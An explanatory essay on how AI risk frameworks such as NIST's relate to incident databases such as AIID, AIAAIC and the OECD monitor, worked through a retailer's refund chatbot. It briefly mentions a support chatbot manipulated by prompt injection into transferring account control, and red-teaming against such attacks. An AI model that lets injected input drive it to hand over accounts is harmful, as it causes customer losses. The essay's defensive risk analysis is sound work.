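# Connecting AI risk frameworks with AI incident databases

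## Risk frameworks and incident databases

An AI risk framework is a scheme for managing AI risks or sorting them into categories. An AI incident database records particular events in which an AI system caused harm or, in some databases, nearly did. Research on AI incidents draws mainly on three general databases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one of them, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The other two are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC Repository, whose initials stand for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies".

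Suppose a retailer's team is about to launch a customer-service chatbot that answers questions about refunds and can change the details on a customer's account. The team has time to fix only a few things before launch and must choose which. Risk frameworks list categories such as misinformation and security vulnerabilities, which apply to almost any chatbot. Incident databases describe specific cases, but these usually involve someone else's system. For example, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) illustrates a security incident with a support chatbot that someone manipulates into transferring control of an account. The retailer's chatbot is similar, but a short description of another company's chatbot doesn't show whether this one has the same weakness or how to fix it. Practitioners, meaning the people who build, buy, deploy, test or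 oversee a particular AI system, mostly have to work out for themselves how the categories and incidents apply to it.

### Harm that happened and harm that could have

Harm is injury, loss or a violation of rights that has already happened to people, property or the environment. Risk is harm that could happen, considered with its likelihood and severity. A near miss is an event that almost caused harm. These terms cause little confusion, but the databases differ on whether an event that harmed nobody can be an "incident".

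The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four types of harm: injury to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. Injury to health includes psychological harm, and harm to property includes financial harm, so a shopper who loses money on a chatbot's bad advice has suffered harm in the OECD's sense.

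In the same scheme, a hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards, along with AI risks more generally. The category is therefore very wide, covering both a chatbot that almost handed over an account and one whose design would allow it to.

The AIID's editors, by contrast, count near misses as incidents. Their definition covers "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part. Atherton and McGregor define "near harm" narrowly, requiring that something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because its own safeguard prevented the harm.

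AIAAIC's definition, which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote, also lets in potential harm, but it has a condition that the other two lack. The event must become public, and it must take the form of "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". Applied to the retailer's chatbot, the three definitions sort the same events roughly like this:

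| Event | OECD | AIID | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot misstates the refund terms and a customer loses money by relying on them | Incident | Incident | Incident, if the loss becomes public |
| A fraudster persuades it to start an account transfer and an employee steps in | Hazard | Incident (near harm) | Probably an incident, if the event becomes public |
| A fraudster tries the same and the chatbot's own identity check blocks it | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Usually not an incident | Doubtful, since nothing was disrupted or lost |
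| The chatbot misstates the refund terms and nobody relies on the answer | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Usually an issue or a product error | Doubtful, for the same reason |

A practitioner looking for near misses has to search both the incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the hazards at the OECD. The underlying news reports do not always show whether an event caused harm or was a near miss. In an early set of labels for 100 incidents, displayed on the AIID site, annotators marked 41 as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. Laws that require companies to report incidents add further definitions, most of them narrower.

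### Frameworks that set out a process

The best-known process framework is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It is voluntary and applies to any sector. Its recommendations fall under four functions:

- **Govern**: the organisation sets its policies on AI risk, decides who answers for what, and trains its staff. This function runs through the other three.
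- **Map**: a team establishes what the system is for, where and by whom it will be used, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
- **Measure**: the team chooses tests and metrics for the risks it has mapped, applies them, and keeps tracking the results after launch.
- **Manage**: the organisation decides which risks to reduce, accept or avoid, puts resources behind those decisions, and plans how to respond when something fails.

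The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each of which states an outcome to reach. For the retailer, Map would mean recording that the chatbot can alter accounts and that customers could lose access or money. Measure might mean testing how often it gets the refund policy wrong. Manage would mean deciding whether it needs permission to change accounts, and Govern would mean giving someone the authority to switch it off. The team has to supply all of these details within the order of work that the framework sets.

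The NIST AI Risk Management Framework refers directly to incident data in one subcategory, Map 5.1, which covers the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. The subcategory lists public incident reports among the evidence a team can use, along with past uses of AI in similar settings. Users decide how to find the relevant reports and how much weight to give them.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers similar topics more formally. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, impact assessments and internal audits through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An annex lists reference controls. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against the standard, but not against NIST's framework. Certification applies to the management system, so a certified retailer can still launch a chatbot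 that misquotes its refund policy.

### A framework that sorts risks

The AI Risk Repository, maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a sorted collection of risks extracted from other people's frameworks. It does not prescribe a process. In November 2026, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks in the repository; in June, MIT's own site had listed more than 1,700 from 65. The total can include the same danger more than once, because several frameworks may describe it in different words and each description is counted as an entry.

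The repository's two taxonomies, or fixed sets of categories, answer different questions. The causal taxonomy is about how a risk comes about, and it has three parts: the entity behind it (a human or an AI), the intent (deliberate or not) and the timing (before or after deployment). Each part also has a category for risks that fit neither option. The domain taxonomy is about the kind of harm. It has seven domains:

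1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors and misuse
5. Human–computer interaction
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

These divide into 24 subdomains, though an older description on the AI Incident Database's site gives 23. A chatbot that misstates refund terms would have the causal labels AI, unintentional and post-deployment, and its domain would be misinformation. The account hijack has clear causal labels (human, intentional and post-deployment), but its domain could be either privacy and security or malicious actors and misuse, depending on whether one looks at the weakness or at the person who exploited it. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses the same categories to label real events.

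### How the three databases work

The AIID began in 2018 as a spreadsheet and opened to the public in November 2020. McGregor (2026) recalls in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that the term "incidents" was chosen because "accidents" and "failures" would have left out intended harms, "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" are not events, and "crashes" and "recalls" were too specific. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, now runs the database. Anyone can submit material, and human editors review it.

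Those editors work with two units that are easy to confuse. A report is a source document such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice. A record, which the AIID calls an incident ID, is the editors' own short account of one event, and it may rest on many reports. A lawsuit that follows a crash therefore goes in as another report on the crash and does not create a new incident. Before opening a record, an editor works through five questions that Atherton and McGregor set:

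1. Is there a specific event?
2. Can one identify an AI system?
3. Did that system help to cause the event?
4. Was there harm or credible near harm?
5. Does at least one source adequately support the essentials?

The editor judges whether the AI caused the harm by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The AI need not be the only or main cause.

The finished record has a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and fields for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found that editors fill in nearly all of these core fields reliably, but the optional classifications less consistently. Editors check that the record matches its sources, preferring primary documents when these are public,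 but they do not investigate the event, so many titles include "allegedly" or "reportedly". Krawczyk and colleagues cite 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports as of March 2026, or about four reports per record. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, give 1,460 incidents, and by mid-May McGregor counted 6,173 reports.

AIAAIC started in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and later became an open resource independent of government and industry. It covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, and controversies as well as incidents. People submit cases through a form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and reviewers check them against the repository's criteria. Reviewers particularly want cases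 of demonstrable harm and cases in which secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. AIAAIC publishes the entries in a public spreadsheet and a web version. The spreadsheet's columns cover the system's developer, deployer and purpose, what triggered the news story, the ethical issues, the harms to outsiders, and the consequences and responses.

A firm current total for AIAAIC is hard to find. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) gives 1,009 incidents and 411 issues for September 2024. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used 1,478 AIAAIC entries, so the repository held at least that many at the time of data collection.

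At the OECD, software does nearly all of this work. The September 2025 version of the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. Event Registry, a commercial service, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into "events". About 1,000 events a day have some connection with AI. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, removes those that look irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards. Another model, o3-mini, uses three of the articles to write the title and summary and fill in fields such as harm type, severity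 and country. To catch duplicates, the program finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini judges whether any of them belongs with it.

This gives the monitor far more reach than a team of volunteers could manage. However, it adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. A lawsuit over a crash, which an AIID editor would file under the original incident, can therefore become a second incident. The OECD does not verify the articles. It also gives two figures for the monitor's output, around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 in another. Mengesha and colleagues report 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in total.

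Some events appear in two or all three databases, so Allmendinger and colleagues merged the duplicates in data from early September 2026. They also dropped the OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part. This left 9,001 incidents since the start of 2016. The AIID and AIAAIC accounted for 2,872 of them, and the other 6,129, about two thirds, came only from the OECD monitor.

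### Incidents, issues and variants

Two years after its launch, the AIID had a backlog of reports that described something worrying but no event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes one case that the editors could not settle. They had received at least nine reports about Israeli security forces using facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints, but knew of no Palestinian whom the system had misidentified. They could wait for a misidentification, or argue that the system's mere existence violated people's rights to privacy and non-discrimination. The editors created a second category, the issue, for an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". In a blog post on the change, McGregor and colleagues gave milder examples, including a news story about researchers who fooled a machine-learning system by altering street signs,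 which was an issue because nobody had yet exploited the weakness on a road.

Variants reduce repetition. If the retailer's chatbot gives 400 customers the same wrong refund terms and all of them lose money, an editor could spend weeks writing 400 nearly identical records. A variant is a further incident with the same AI system, similar causes and similar harm, and editors can list it under the first record with its own number. Atherton and McGregor keep the category narrow by advising editors to link two events as related incidents instead if the system in either is unknown. McGregor and colleagues also wanted collections of variants to show which inputs had led a system to do harm, so that developers could turn those inputs into safety tests.

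*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to align the AIID's "issue" category with the OECD's "hazard" category. The October 2026 edition of the editors' guide still uses "issue". Renaming the category would not be enough to align them, because the OECD classifies near misses as hazards, while the AIID classifies them as incidents.

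Computer security offers a model for separating issues from incidents. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives known software weaknesses standard identifiers, so that everyone can refer to a flaw by the same name. A flaw in a web-server library is a vulnerability, separate from any leak of private data from a server that uses the library. Administrators can patch the flaw without waiting for a leak, and McGregor and colleagues wanted AI issues to prompt the same kind of early repair.

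The idea of a shared archive of past failures came from aviation, as did the word "incident", although the AI Incident Database (AIID) uses it differently. In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, and an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of one. The AIID's *Defining an "AI Incident"* gives the example of a cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew puts it out quickly and an accident if it burns them. The AIID's own use of "incident" covers both. NASA's voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System is also a precedent for merging several reports into one record, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes.

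The US aviation database and CVE, on which the AIID was modeled, both have better source information than the AIID does. The aviation database draws on flight logs and expert investigations, while the AIID relies largely on journalism. A CVE entry normally identifies the affected product and versions, so an administrator can check a list of installed software for them. The retailer cannot do this with an AIID record, because the record may not name the model behind another company's chatbot. Atherton and McGregor also caution that a product can change a great deal while keeping its name, so even a named model may not be enough to tell whether the problem applies.

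### A class of events and a single event

Each entry in a risk framework describes a class of possible events, while each record in an incident database describes a single event. The category "misinformation" has no specific date, deployer or victim. It covers false statements about a retailer's refund policy, fabricated court citations and many events that have not happened yet. The record of a hijacked support chatbot covers only that chatbot, and it includes the permissions and checks the chatbot had at the time only if the reports mention them.

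Allmendinger and colleagues faced this problem when they compared incidents with the risks that companies had previously disclosed to investors. They note that a warning written in advance "can name only the kind of harm that may occur", so they matched incidents to disclosures by type of harm rather than by wording. That is enough for counting, but the retailer's team also has to work out which details of the hijacking mattered and which were particular to the other company. It then has to add the details of its own chatbot to the risk category, starting with the chatbot's ability to change accounts.

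## Why frameworks leave the specifics to practitioners

A common complaint about risk frameworks is that they are too abstract to act on. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* repeats it, citing other papers and giving "Valid & Reliable", from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, as an example of a broad category. Set out as an argument, the complaint runs:

1. To act on a risk, a practitioner has to know the conditions under which it would cause harm in one particular system.
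2. Framework entries leave those conditions out so that they can apply to many systems.
3. A framework alone therefore doesn't tell a practitioner what to change.

The conclusion mostly survives, but both of the claims behind it are too strong as they stand.

### When the conditions matter

The retailer's chatbot could misstate the refund terms for several reasons, each with a different fix. If it retrieves last year's policy page, the team can delete that page. If it retrieves the right page but drops the exception for sale items, the team can test the exceptions. If it answers without retrieving any page, the team can block refund answers that have no source. A team that knows only that its risk is "misinformation" cannot tell which fix it needs.

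Some of the conditions lie outside the software. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) argue that organisations should govern the "AI system-in-use", meaning the model together with the workflow and supervision around it and people's habits of relying on it. When the retailer's chatbot gives a wrong answer about refunds, the damage is greater if staff refuse to honour it after the customer has posted the goods than if they honour it.

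Practitioners also have to judge which conditions of a past incident apply to a new product. In their paper on *RiskLens*, a tool that matches new products with old incidents, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) note that two products can share a technology but differ in their users, data practices or safeguards. An incident from an unrelated industry may still reveal the relevant failure mechanism.

Some controls work even if a practitioner doesn't know how a system would fail. If the retailer takes away the chatbot's permission to change accounts, no fraudster can use the chatbot to hijack one, whatever wording they try. An off switch also works without a diagnosis, and one of the NIST framework's outcomes, Manage 2.4, covers mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that isn't working as intended. But these controls also remove useful features. The retailer presumably gave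 the chatbot access to accounts because customers wanted it, and to keep that feature, a team has to know which check would fail and how. The claim therefore holds for targeted fixes, but much less for removing permissions or shutting a system down.

### One subcategory, three documents

The subcategory Measure 2.5 covers validity and reliability, and NIST has elaborated on it twice. Comparing the three documents shows how much detail each adds.

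NIST intended its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) to be "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". Measure 2.5 requires that the system "is demonstrated to be valid and reliable" and that someone documents how far its performance generalises beyond the conditions in which the technology was developed. The retailer's team can't tell from this what counts as a valid refund answer or how many answers to test.

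The next document is the Playbook, an online companion with suggested actions for every subcategory. NIST's *Measure*, the page for the Measure function, lists 15 for this one. They include defining "the operating conditions and socio-technical context" in which the team will validate the system, logging attempts to use the system outside its limits, and deciding in advance what happens after an alert. Another is to check construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. If the retailer's team had planned to judge refund answers by customer satisfaction scores, this check would help it notice that a customer can be satisfied with a wrong answer. But the suggestions have to suit a loan-scoring model as well as a chatbot, so NIST can't specify the operating conditions and leaves the team to define them.

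NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) is the most specific of the three. It adapts the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. The Profile describes 12 risks, including confabulation, which it defines as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". Two of its six actions under Measure 2.5 carry the confabulation label. One is to avoid extrapolating from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments", which would rule out launching a chatbot just because a few colleagues tried it and liked it. The other is to "review and verify sources and citations" in the system's output, both before and after launch.

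Here, finally, is a test that the retailer could run: ask the chatbot about refunds, open the page it cites, and see whether the page supports the answer. The team still has to work out:

- which questions to ask (sale items, gifts, opened goods, orders from abroad);
- what to do about an outdated policy page, since a chatbot that quotes it faithfully will pass the citation check and still mislead the customer;
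- how many wrong answers are too many;
- what to change if the chatbot fails.

NIST deliberately left the third of these open. Its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear, because the acceptable level depends on how the AI is used. The others depend on facts about the retailer that no outside body could know.

NIST's Profile addresses the account hijack better. It explains prompt injection, in which an attacker writes input that makes a system behave in unintended ways, and under Measure 2.7 it recommends red-teaming against it, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. A security tester could start from that. Framework entries can therefore include a real failure mechanism, but they leave out the details of the deployment, which here are the chatbot permissions an attacker would want and the identity check that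 stands in the way.

The extra documents help less with incidents than one would expect. The Profile lists six actions for Map 5.1, the subcategory that names public incident reports as evidence, but none mentions such reports. Two deal with content provenance (tracing where content came from), perhaps because the working group behind the Profile concentrated on governance, provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. The Profile does mention past incidents elsewhere. Under Map 1.1, a plan for measuring risks may include them, and a Govern action has organisations check suppliers against incident or vulnerability databases.

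The clearest instruction is in the Playbook, under Measure 2.6, which covers safety. NIST suggests recreating the circumstances of "past known incidents or near-misses" and testing the system in them, and the references include both the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. The retailer needs this link between the framework and the databases, but the suggestion is one line long and comes with no method for finding a relevant incident or extracting its conditions from a news report.

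Some frameworks only sort risks and don't explain how to measure them. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) reviews existing schemes by asking whether they lead to an actual measurement or "stop at the catalog". It observes that the MIT AI Risk Repository does not show how to measure any individual risk, and adds that MIT never set out to do so.

### What following the framework would settle

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) goes further, arguing that an organisation can comply fully with the NIST framework and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. It contrasts this with aviation, where regulators issue airworthiness certificates rather than leaving airlines to "map risk".

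This is too strong. Under Measure 2.6, an organisation demonstrates that its system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. Under Manage 1.1, it determines whether deployment should go ahead. A hospital that had really achieved both outcomes would know whether to deploy its system, but it would have decided by its own standard, which could be lax and which no regulator would have to accept. That is a fair objection to voluntary frameworks, but it concerns who gives permission. The retailer's team has an earlier problem, which is that the framework describes the state it should reach and the team doesn't know which changes would get it there.

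A team that knew the conditions would still need a control that works against them. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) sorts controls into a taxonomy and calls matching them to risks "a critical next step".

### How practitioners use frameworks

The argument so far rests on documents, and there is little direct evidence of what happens when a team applies the NIST framework to a product. Field studies that follow a team through the process are hard to find. When NIST published the framework, it left evaluations of its effectiveness to "future NIST activities" and encouraged organisations to evaluate their own use of it. Three years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still reported limited evidence that AI risk management practices work in the real world.

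In the closest recent study, Simons and Broniatowski gave the framework to a language model, GPT-5.5, rather than to people, and had it play four roles at a consumer lender: an enterprise executive, a line executive, a middle manager and the system's owner. Each role dealt with two systems, a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan risk and an assistant, built on a large language model, that helps underwriters. Each role faced three difficult situations with each system: a borderline loan refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, and staff who had gradually come to rely on the system too much. The study collected five responses for each of the 24 combinations, and a language model scored all 120 against a fixed rubric, with component scores from 0 to 2.

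The simulated staff generally managed to turn the framework's language into tasks for their own roles. Whether those tasks improved decisions elsewhere in the organisation depended strongly on the role, because only some roles gave staff a way to get a problem to someone with the authority to fix it. The framework also fitted the loan-scoring model better than the underwriters' assistant, whose risks arose largely from how people used it. Plausible risk reduction was the rarest result, appearing only in some of the cases where the work had governance value and the framework fully fitted the system.

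If real organisations behave this way, critics are wrong to blame abstraction. A middle manager at the retailer might work out exactly what is wrong with the refund answers and have no power to delay the launch. However, the study is weak evidence for this. Simons and Broniatowski say they weren't trying to predict how real staff would behave. A language model with the whole framework in its prompt will also translate it fluently and invent plausible local details where it has none, which is the step critics say real teams find hard. And the result about risk reduction is partly built into the scoring. The rubric defines risk reduction as something that valuable governance brings about, so it could hardly appear without governance value.

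Studies of practitioners exist, but they asked about related subjects. Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 AI risk and safety professionals in nine sectors, 31 in video interviews and 11 in writing. They then surveyed 44 people, 29 of whom had taken part in the consultations. They asked how people monitor AI risks and incidents, what they find hardest about staying informed, and whether a proposed way of classifying incidents would help. The sample is reasonable for designing a classification scheme but provides weaker evidence about frameworks, since a person can keep up with incidents and still not know what to do about them. It also included many people who don't run products, including 14 of the 44 survey respondents, who worked in research and academia.

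*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) tested a process for outsiders to assess an organisation's AI system. Three of the experts interviewed suggested that companies would be more willing to take part in a version designed for a specific domain. One of the three couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance at all, because internal teams usually know the business and the system better. These are a few opinions about a different framework, but they fit the view that local knowledge is scarce and that the people who have it work inside the company.

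*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management and reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Under the NIST framework, organisations describe their own intended uses and settings. If most of them skip the corresponding work on misuse, a general framework leaves the specifics to people who often don't supply them.

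### Generality by design

In NIST's defence, it left out the specifics deliberately. It describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps", and says users can borrow as many or as few suggestions as they like. A detailed rule for refund chatbots would be useless to a hospital, and probably to a retailer with a different refund policy. NIST has kept to this approach in its newer work. A draft it released in August 2026 sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations and avoid one-size-fits-all tests, according to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

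Adding detail to frameworks might also be the wrong way to help practitioners. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from disasters in other industries to AI, treats checklists and metrics as critical but puts more weight on turning the framework's concerns into a whole risk management system. Such a system would have to catch problems that arise between the AI and its surroundings as well as inside the AI. According to the paper, few if any known approaches in computing do this.

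Nobody can fairly blame a general framework such as NIST's for being general, but this defence doesn't answer the argument, because it concedes that the specifics have to come from somewhere else. It also overlooks the duplicated work. If a thousand retailers launch similar chatbots, each has to discover the problem of outdated policy pages for itself, even though the news may already have covered it happening to one of them.

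### Profiles for particular sectors

NIST's own remedy is the profile, a version of the framework adapted to a particular setting. The framework gives hiring and fair housing as examples. A good hiring profile could save each employer much of the work by listing the applicable laws, the groups likely to be harmed, and the tests employers already use.

Guidance for specific sectors is arriving slowly. NIST's Generative AI Profile is "cross-sectoral", so it adds detail about a technology but hardly any about where it is used. Tech Jacks Solutions, a private website, reports that in April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, covering energy, water and transport operators. That note is only a step towards a finished profile, and it appeared more than three years after the AI Risk Management Framework. Meanwhile, NIST has started to revise the framework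 and will revise the Playbook afterwards.

Software could do some of the narrowing sooner. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) comes with a set of tools called Risk Atlas Nexus, which stores several risk taxonomies, maps them to one another, and uses a language model to pick the risks most relevant to a described use. This would give the retailer a short list instead of a catalogue of hundreds of risks, but the entries would be as general as before.

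Profiles and tools like these can address much of the complaint. A profile for retail chatbots could list risks that most shops share, such as outdated policy pages and account changes made without a second identity check. It couldn't include the permissions this retailer gave its chatbot. The team would still have to account for those, but it would have much less work to do.

### The danger of preparing for the last failure

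The remaining argument for general guidance is that detailed guidance would naturally be based on past failures, so it can miss new ones. A list of conditions drawn from chatbots that could only answer questions would have missed what goes wrong once a chatbot can make changes to accounts. NIST says it designed the framework to address new risks as they emerge, and broad categories go out of date more slowly than detailed ones.

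The Generative AI Profile shows the trade-off. NIST limited it to risks that had empirical evidence in 2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. Its discussion of biological weapons, for example, cites research finding that the language models of the time gave would-be attackers little more help than a search engine. The next generation of models could make that finding out of date, but the category "chemical and biological weapons" would still apply.

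But broad categories last because they are general, which also makes them little help in predicting specific failures. "Misinformation" will describe a chatbot's next false claim about refunds once it has happened, but a team can't use the category to work out beforehand what form the failure will take. Somebody has to imagine the failure in advance, and as Ziosi and colleagues note, methods for anticipating misuse are immature, especially for systems whose abilities depend on how people prompt them and which tools they can reach.

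So this defence is an argument against building a framework only from incidents, which few people would want to do. It gives the retailer no reason to ignore recorded incidents. The retailer's team can test its chatbot against the attack that hijacked another company's chatbot and still set aside an afternoon for attacks that nobody has tried yet.

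## How predicted risks compare with recorded harms

A framework without specifics could still help a team decide where to look first, as long as the kinds of risk that fill it are the kinds that go on to cause harm. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) probably tests this most directly. It sorts risks that developers describe, risks that researchers describe and harms in the AI Incident Database (AIID) into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository.

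### Three sources in the same seven categories

The developers' risks came from model cards, the short documents that developers publish with a model to describe its uses, performance and limits. In July 2024, Rao and colleagues found 461,181 model cards in the public listings on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They searched the cards for terms such as "limitations", "bias" and "misuse", and found risk sections in 64,116 of them. In 52,983 of these, the developer had left the template's request for risk details unanswered, and many others were copies, so only 2,672 cards had unique risk sections.

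The language model GPT-4o extracted each risk as a short phrase and assigned it to a domain. Because its answers varied, Rao and colleagues ran each classification three times and kept a category only if it appeared in at least two runs. They used the same procedure on the 869 incidents in the AIID as of January 2025, which were based on 4,406 media reports. They took the risks described by researchers from the MIT repository, which then contained 967 risks from 43 frameworks, and kept the labels that MIT's staff had assigned by hand.

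| MIT domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | about 40%, combined with system safety | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | included in the 40% above | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
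| Human–computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

(The 40% is what the other five researcher shares leave over.)

Developers wrote mostly about bias and about models that don't work well, often in technical detail, such as trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens. These two domains made up 81% of their mentions but 51% of the incidents, so Rao and colleagues consider the developers' concerns valid but given too much weight. Socioeconomic harm, overreliance on AI and privacy made up a far larger share of the risks researchers mentioned than of the incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups have "blind spots" for malicious use and misinformation.

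They also write in their introduction that malicious use and misinformation account for the largest share of incidents, but in their own figures these two domains add up to 35%, compared with 51% for bias and system failures.

The developer column is discouraging for someone choosing a model. If the retailer's team read the card of the model behind its chatbot, it would probably learn something about bias and accuracy but almost nothing about fraud. The few relevant entries can also be too vague to use. One card for a text-to-video model lists the risk "outputs realistic faces". Rao and colleagues connect this to incidents such as a deepfake scam that cost Canadian immigrants thousands of dollars, but note that the phrase could cover many other harms and doesn't help prevent any of them.

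### How far to trust the percentages

Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the MIT repository, where it agreed with the human labels 83% of the time. In a separate check on 50 risks from model cards, agreement was 84%. Both tests used short descriptions of risks, and news accounts of events may be easier or harder to classify.

GPT-4o's errors could also bias the comparison. It wrongly put 32 of the repository's risks under malicious use and 26 under misinformation, the two domains that researchers supposedly overlook. GPT-4o labeled the incidents, while humans labeled the researchers' risks. If GPT-4o puts too many incidents in those two domains, malicious use and misinformation would seem more common among incidents than in the frameworks even if the real mix were identical. Thirty-two risks is about 3% of the repository, and the gap between incidents and frameworks for malicious use is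 only five percentage points.

The bias may be smaller than that, because GPT-4o probably also missed some risks that belonged under malicious use. Rao and colleagues add that many of the errors are defensible, since the domains overlap. Still, this is weak evidence that researchers underrate malicious use. The evidence about developers is much stronger. GPT-4o labelled both the model cards and the incidents, so it would have to be very inconsistent to produce shares of 4% and 22% if the true shares were equal.

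Copying probably didn't create the pattern. The developer column counts all 37,401 mentions, including duplicates, so a card that thousands of people reused counts thousands of times. But Rao and colleagues give the same two leading figures, 44% and 37%, for the 2,863 distinct risks in their catalogue.

Counts for the smallest domains are the least reliable. The socioeconomic and environmental domain had 4 per cent of the 869 incidents, or about 35. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used a June 2026 export from MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which labels the same database with a different automated classifier. Only 24 of the export's 1,498 incidents were in this domain. Because the database had grown, the lower count must come mostly from how the two classifiers treat borderline cases.

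### What generative AI did to the mix

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, selected 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC in which generative AI was at fault. Two of the researchers coded every incident by hand, without automated labels, recording who suffered harm, the one or two most severe harms, and every failure that contributed. They coded a random 10% as training, then worked independently and discussed each disagreement until they agreed.

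| Where the failure arose | Incidents | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the system | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination, meaning false claims stated as fact (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection or use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | Uses the developer had not anticipated (6) |

An incident can appear in more than one row. For example, when lawyers submitted invented cases to a court, Li and colleagues recorded both a hallucination and improper use, because the harm would not have happened without both a false answer and a person who didn't check it.

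Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system. Some were the subjects of deepfakes, and others were magazine editors who had to close submissions because they received so many machine-written stories. The most common category was harm to autonomy, largely through impersonation, and all but one of these cases harmed non-users. Users were most often harmed by hallucinations.

An earlier analysis found nearly the reverse. *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (Velázquez and colleagues, 2024) classified 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and, according to Li and colleagues, found that most of the harm was unintended and fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. This is plausible, since a deepfake nearly always depicts someone other than its creator, but Velázquez and colleagues also used a different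 method, in which language models classified the incidents.

The hand coding has its own weakness, because the coders assumed the worst case when a report didn't show whether anyone had come to harm. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong. The results are therefore better evidence of how generative AI can hurt people than of how much harm it has done.

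A company also shouldn't set its priorities by the totals alone. Malicious use was the largest group by far, but it consisted largely of deepfakes, which a refund chatbot doesn't produce. The retailer should care more about the 56 hallucinations and the only 19 incidents in which someone used adversarial prompts to make a system misbehave. Those 19 are the closest match to the hijacked support chatbot.

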